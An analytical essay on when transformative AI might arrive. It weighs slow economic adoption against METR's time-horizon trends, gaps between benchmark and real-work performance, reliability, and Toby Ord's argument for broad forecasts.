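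The statistics should become more informative fairly soon. If the share of tasks doubles every year, it will reach 46% by the end of 2028, which implies a productivity gain of over 11%. Economists could hardly miss a gain that large. If the share rises by two percentage points a year instead, the gain will be about 3%, and economists might still be arguing about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most evidence of rapid adoption because having access to AI is not the same as using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use of reasoning rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to it automatically. Much of what had looked like slow human adaptation came from users having to pick the model from an awkward menu, which OpenAI fixed in one release.

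### Workers that reorganise themselves

All this evidence concerns AI that people use as a tool. Forecasters with short timelines expect something closer to a remote employee, who reads the firm's documents, asks questions and uses the same software as everyone else. A firm could take on such a worker without redesigning anything. Narayanan replies that the electric motor was also a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, and that it achieved little on its own.

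The analogy with electric motors is weakest here, because a motor could not redesign the factory. People had to learn how through decades of trial and error. AI that could do everything people do could also do the redesigning. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees whether AI could do this as the only fundamental disagreement left, and has yet to hear why AI could never learn some human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing the task and train AI on the recordings. Existing firms would not have to change either, because new firms built around AI could undercut them.

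In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that AI would do any task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what needs doing next, because leaving it to AI would expose them to "unknown unknowns". In July he told an audience that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the AI behaved as intended. He said politics should prevent it, though he acknowledges that success is not guaranteed. He may well be right, but a reason to resist this outcome makes it less likely only if governments act on it, and keep acting while AI-run firms elsewhere grow faster.

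Some delays would remain no matter who ran the firms. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Under today's rules, a drug that AI discovered in 2028 would reach the public between 2038 and 2043. Robots need factories, and GATE's building costs suggest that building them quickly is expensive. But even in the wasteful case above, where half the money is lost, the stock of capital triples in a year. If AI supplied the labour and found the investment worthwhile, construction would more plausibly delay the change by several years than by several decades.

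The length of the lag therefore depends on what kind of AI arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2040 has to say which obstacles AGI itself could not help remove. She can't simply assume the lag will match the 40 years that factories took, or the pace at which offices have taken up chatbots. Medical trials and laws that voters want to keep are good candidates for such obstacles. The time people need to learn new software is less plausible, since the AI would be using the software.

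Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is an even weaker reason to expect AI that automates AI research to arrive late. The companies developing that AI are also its first users, and they don't need hospitals or courts to change first. Slow adoption could still delay research indirectly, by leaving these companies with less revenue for chips or less experience for their models to learn from. So far revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Experience of physical and unrecorded work is harder to get, and Narayanan's argument gives some support to Erdil's on that point.

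## Whether measured capability trends fit a date near 2040

Erdil, the LEAP panel and the surveyed AI researchers give late dates for what AI will be able to do, which slow adoption cannot explain. Critics think such dates no longer fit the measurements. They argue that if current trends last even a few more years, AI will do software tasks that take a person a month, and then a year, well before 2030. Anyone who still expects AGI or full automation around 2040 has to explain why the trends will slow or why they will stop mattering.

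After METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz thinks it is "a clear mistake" to give superintelligence no real chance of arriving in 2027. His criticism applies to forecasts that exclude the next few years, but not to Erdil's, which gives an intelligence explosion a 10 to 20% chance within three years.

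A forecaster with a median of 2040 also has to justify putting half the probability after that year. The usual evidence against such late dates is METR's time horizon trend, which the AI Futures Project called the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

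METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

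ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α for a given β, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side equals zero, meaning the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.6, an illustrative value, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds on about 35% of 54-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours.

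A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A time horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies between tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

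By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon had been about one hour in March 2025, so it doubled every 4.2 months on average over those 20 months.

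### From 27 hours to a year of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. The table extrapolates the 50% time horizon from 27 hours in November 2026, first at METR's latest pace and then at the pre-2024 pace of one doubling every seven months.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
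| One work year | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| 1,000 work years | 16.2 | 58 months (September 2031) | 113 months (April 2036) |

If progress returned to the older trend, AI would reach month-long tasks only nine months later and year-long tasks less than two years later. Setting a higher threshold doesn't support a late forecast much either, because both trends reach even thousand-year tasks before 2040, though it is hard to imagine a single task that would take one person that long. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon in November 2040 would be more than 200,000 work years.

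Requiring an 80% success rate also makes only a modest difference if the trend holds. The longest 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026. From there, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028 at the faster pace and in autumn 2029 at the slower one.

Some people who take the trend seriously expect a further delay. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) allowed about two years between 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks and the full automation of research engineering. Adding two years to the dates above gives 2030 or 2031. The same forecast predicted that AI would reach 50% success on two-week tasks around the start of 2028, but at METR's latest pace this would happen in May 2027.

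### How sharply the trend would have to bend

For AI to reach year-long tasks only in November 2040, the length of tasks it can complete would have to double every 27 months on average, seven and a half times as long as a doubling takes now. If the slowdown were gradual, each doubling would have to take about 1.8 times as long as the one before.

Limits on computing power would probably not slow the trend enough to fit a date near 2040. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of time horizons slows in proportion to the growth of compute. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 10. Even if that happened today, AI would reach year-long tasks around the end of 2031. A forecaster who relies on a slowdown needs another cause as well, such as diminishing returns from reinforcement learning.

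Progress shows little sign of slowing so far, since METR's doubling time has kept getting shorter. Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and AI solved important open problems in mathematics decades before surveyed researchers expected. Progress could still slow later, because past exponential growth doesn't show when that growth will end.

The trend could instead be partly an effect of how METR measures it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, including those for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

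ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which might bias the doubling time. Stronger engineers would finish sooner than typical professionals, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are. Correcting for this would raise the estimate of recent growth and strengthen the critics' case.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different flaw, which is that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked. But the best models had passed that range by March 2025, and their horizons have grown about 27-fold since. Another easy stretch, or a hard one, could lie beyond the tasks METR has tested, and nobody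 can tell which from the present data.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more general objection that no measure of AI has an even scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. He concludes that claims of exponential improvement and claims that AI is hitting a wall are both poorly founded. His argument is a good reason not to read "twice the horizon" as "twice as capable", but it doesn't explain why an AI that could do a year of programming unaided would still be unable to do most desk jobs.

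### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

METR itself explains that its tasks are self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored this way. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which is much more than the chart measures.

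METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result also counts against the shortest forecasts. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and evaluation designs can improve before any of them are useful.

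Tests closer to ordinary work give mixed results. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, tests whether software maintainers would accept code changes written by AI. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison by Anthropic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

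In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) inferred models' 80% horizons, the length of tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, from benchmark scores and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's results on their own research tasks. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the inferred horizon was 133 times as long as the one on OpenAI's tasks, which implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

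Gaps this large don't by themselves imply a date near 2040. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, and a 133-fold gap is seven. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail benchmark horizons by only about one and a half to two years. With a doubling every seven months, they would trail by three to four years. The delay would be much longer only if horizons on real work also grew more slowly than those on benchmarks. Naam argues that they do, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

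### Reliability

OpenAI's success rates for agents on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. The next table shows METR's type of curve fitted to those rates, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Mid-2029 |
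| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | Early 2041 |

The 80% figure for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Taken at face value, the table supports both camps. Agents are quickly getting better at attempting long tasks but are hardly becoming more dependable on short ones. A forecaster who thinks jobs require dependable work could use the second row to defend a date near 2040.

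But that defence is fragile. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be doubling every ten months, and AI would reach month-long tasks in 2034. If it had been 36%, the 80% horizon would hardly have grown. The 50% row barely changes in either case. Changes in what researchers delegate may also have affected the rates. And, as Naam's critics have pointed out, some of the tasks may be impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, agents would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

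On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of eight minutes, which is nearly eight doublings behind, or a little over two years at the current pace. A need for very high reliability can therefore delay automation by decades only if reliability improves much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures are slight evidence of such a gap, but they cover only seven months at one company.

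### Learning on the job and physical work

METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An employee who knows the project well might do the same work much faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an experienced employee's daily work. If AI cannot build up that kind of knowledge, it might keep performing like a new hire, however long its horizon on self-contained tasks.

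But it is hard to see how an AI could reach very long time horizons with such a weakness. Anyone who spends a month on an unfamiliar system has to learn how it works along the way, and an AI would have to do something similar to complete the same task. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that the limits on time horizons reflect how poorly models learn as they work, and that a real advance in continual learning might remove those limits entirely. This argument is weaker for jobs that depend on knowing particular customers or colleagues, because METR's tasks don't require that kind of knowledge.

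METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, follow exponential trends similar to software's but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a thousandth as long as software's would need ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take three years at today's pace and about six at the older one.

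Physical work is the most plausible exception. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time at a certain kind of manual task that takes a person about a minute and a half, roughly a thousandth of the 27-hour software horizon. If the robot's horizon doubles every 13 months, it will reach month-long tasks in 2040. Many manual jobs consist mostly of short tasks, so robots might not need horizons that long, but they would need to be very reliable and cheap. A date near 2040 for full automation is therefore compatible with software trends continuing unchanged. This argument does not support a similar date for AGI or TED-AI, which require only cognitive work.

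### Toby Ord's case for a broad forecast

Even if all these measurements are accurate, they may not settle the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because nobody has enough evidence to date transformative AI precisely.

Ord gives two main reasons against a narrow forecast. The first is that well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that the others almost never see the matter more clearly. The second is that the experts themselves are unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% range for TED-AI ran from about one year to 25 years away. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for the automation of remote jobs, whose distributions overlapped a great deal even though their medians were very different.

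The measurements partly support Ord. METR's chart gives a fairly precise date for when AI could do programming tasks that take a person a month, but nobody knows how long AI would then take to transform society. A forecast that extends past 2040 is therefore reasonable, and most critics' forecasts also extend that far. Ord and Mowshowitz also agree that plans should work whether transformative AI arrives early or late. Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't justify believing whichever date one likes.

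But a forecast can be broad without having a late median. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years away, so its end is about 33 times as distant as its start. For Kokotajlo's range, the ratio is 25. The two forecasts are almost equally broad by this measure, yet when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Ord's was 2038. Some of that gap comes from the different events they were forecasting, and the rest must come from different views about what is likely rather than from the breadth of the forecasts.

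Ord's method also requires him to update his forecast when the experts change theirs. Since he wrote, Lifland and colleagues have moved their dates earlier, and Erdil's median is now more than 20 years earlier than it was in 2023. Mixing their current views would give an earlier median than mixing the old ones.

A late median therefore implies a view about how far the measured trends will carry over to other work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive by 2038 if the trends carry over and has a 30% chance of arriving by then if they don't. A forecaster whose median is 2038 would then be giving the trends only a 29% chance of carrying over. If that chance were 50%, transformative AI would have a 65% chance of arriving by 2038.
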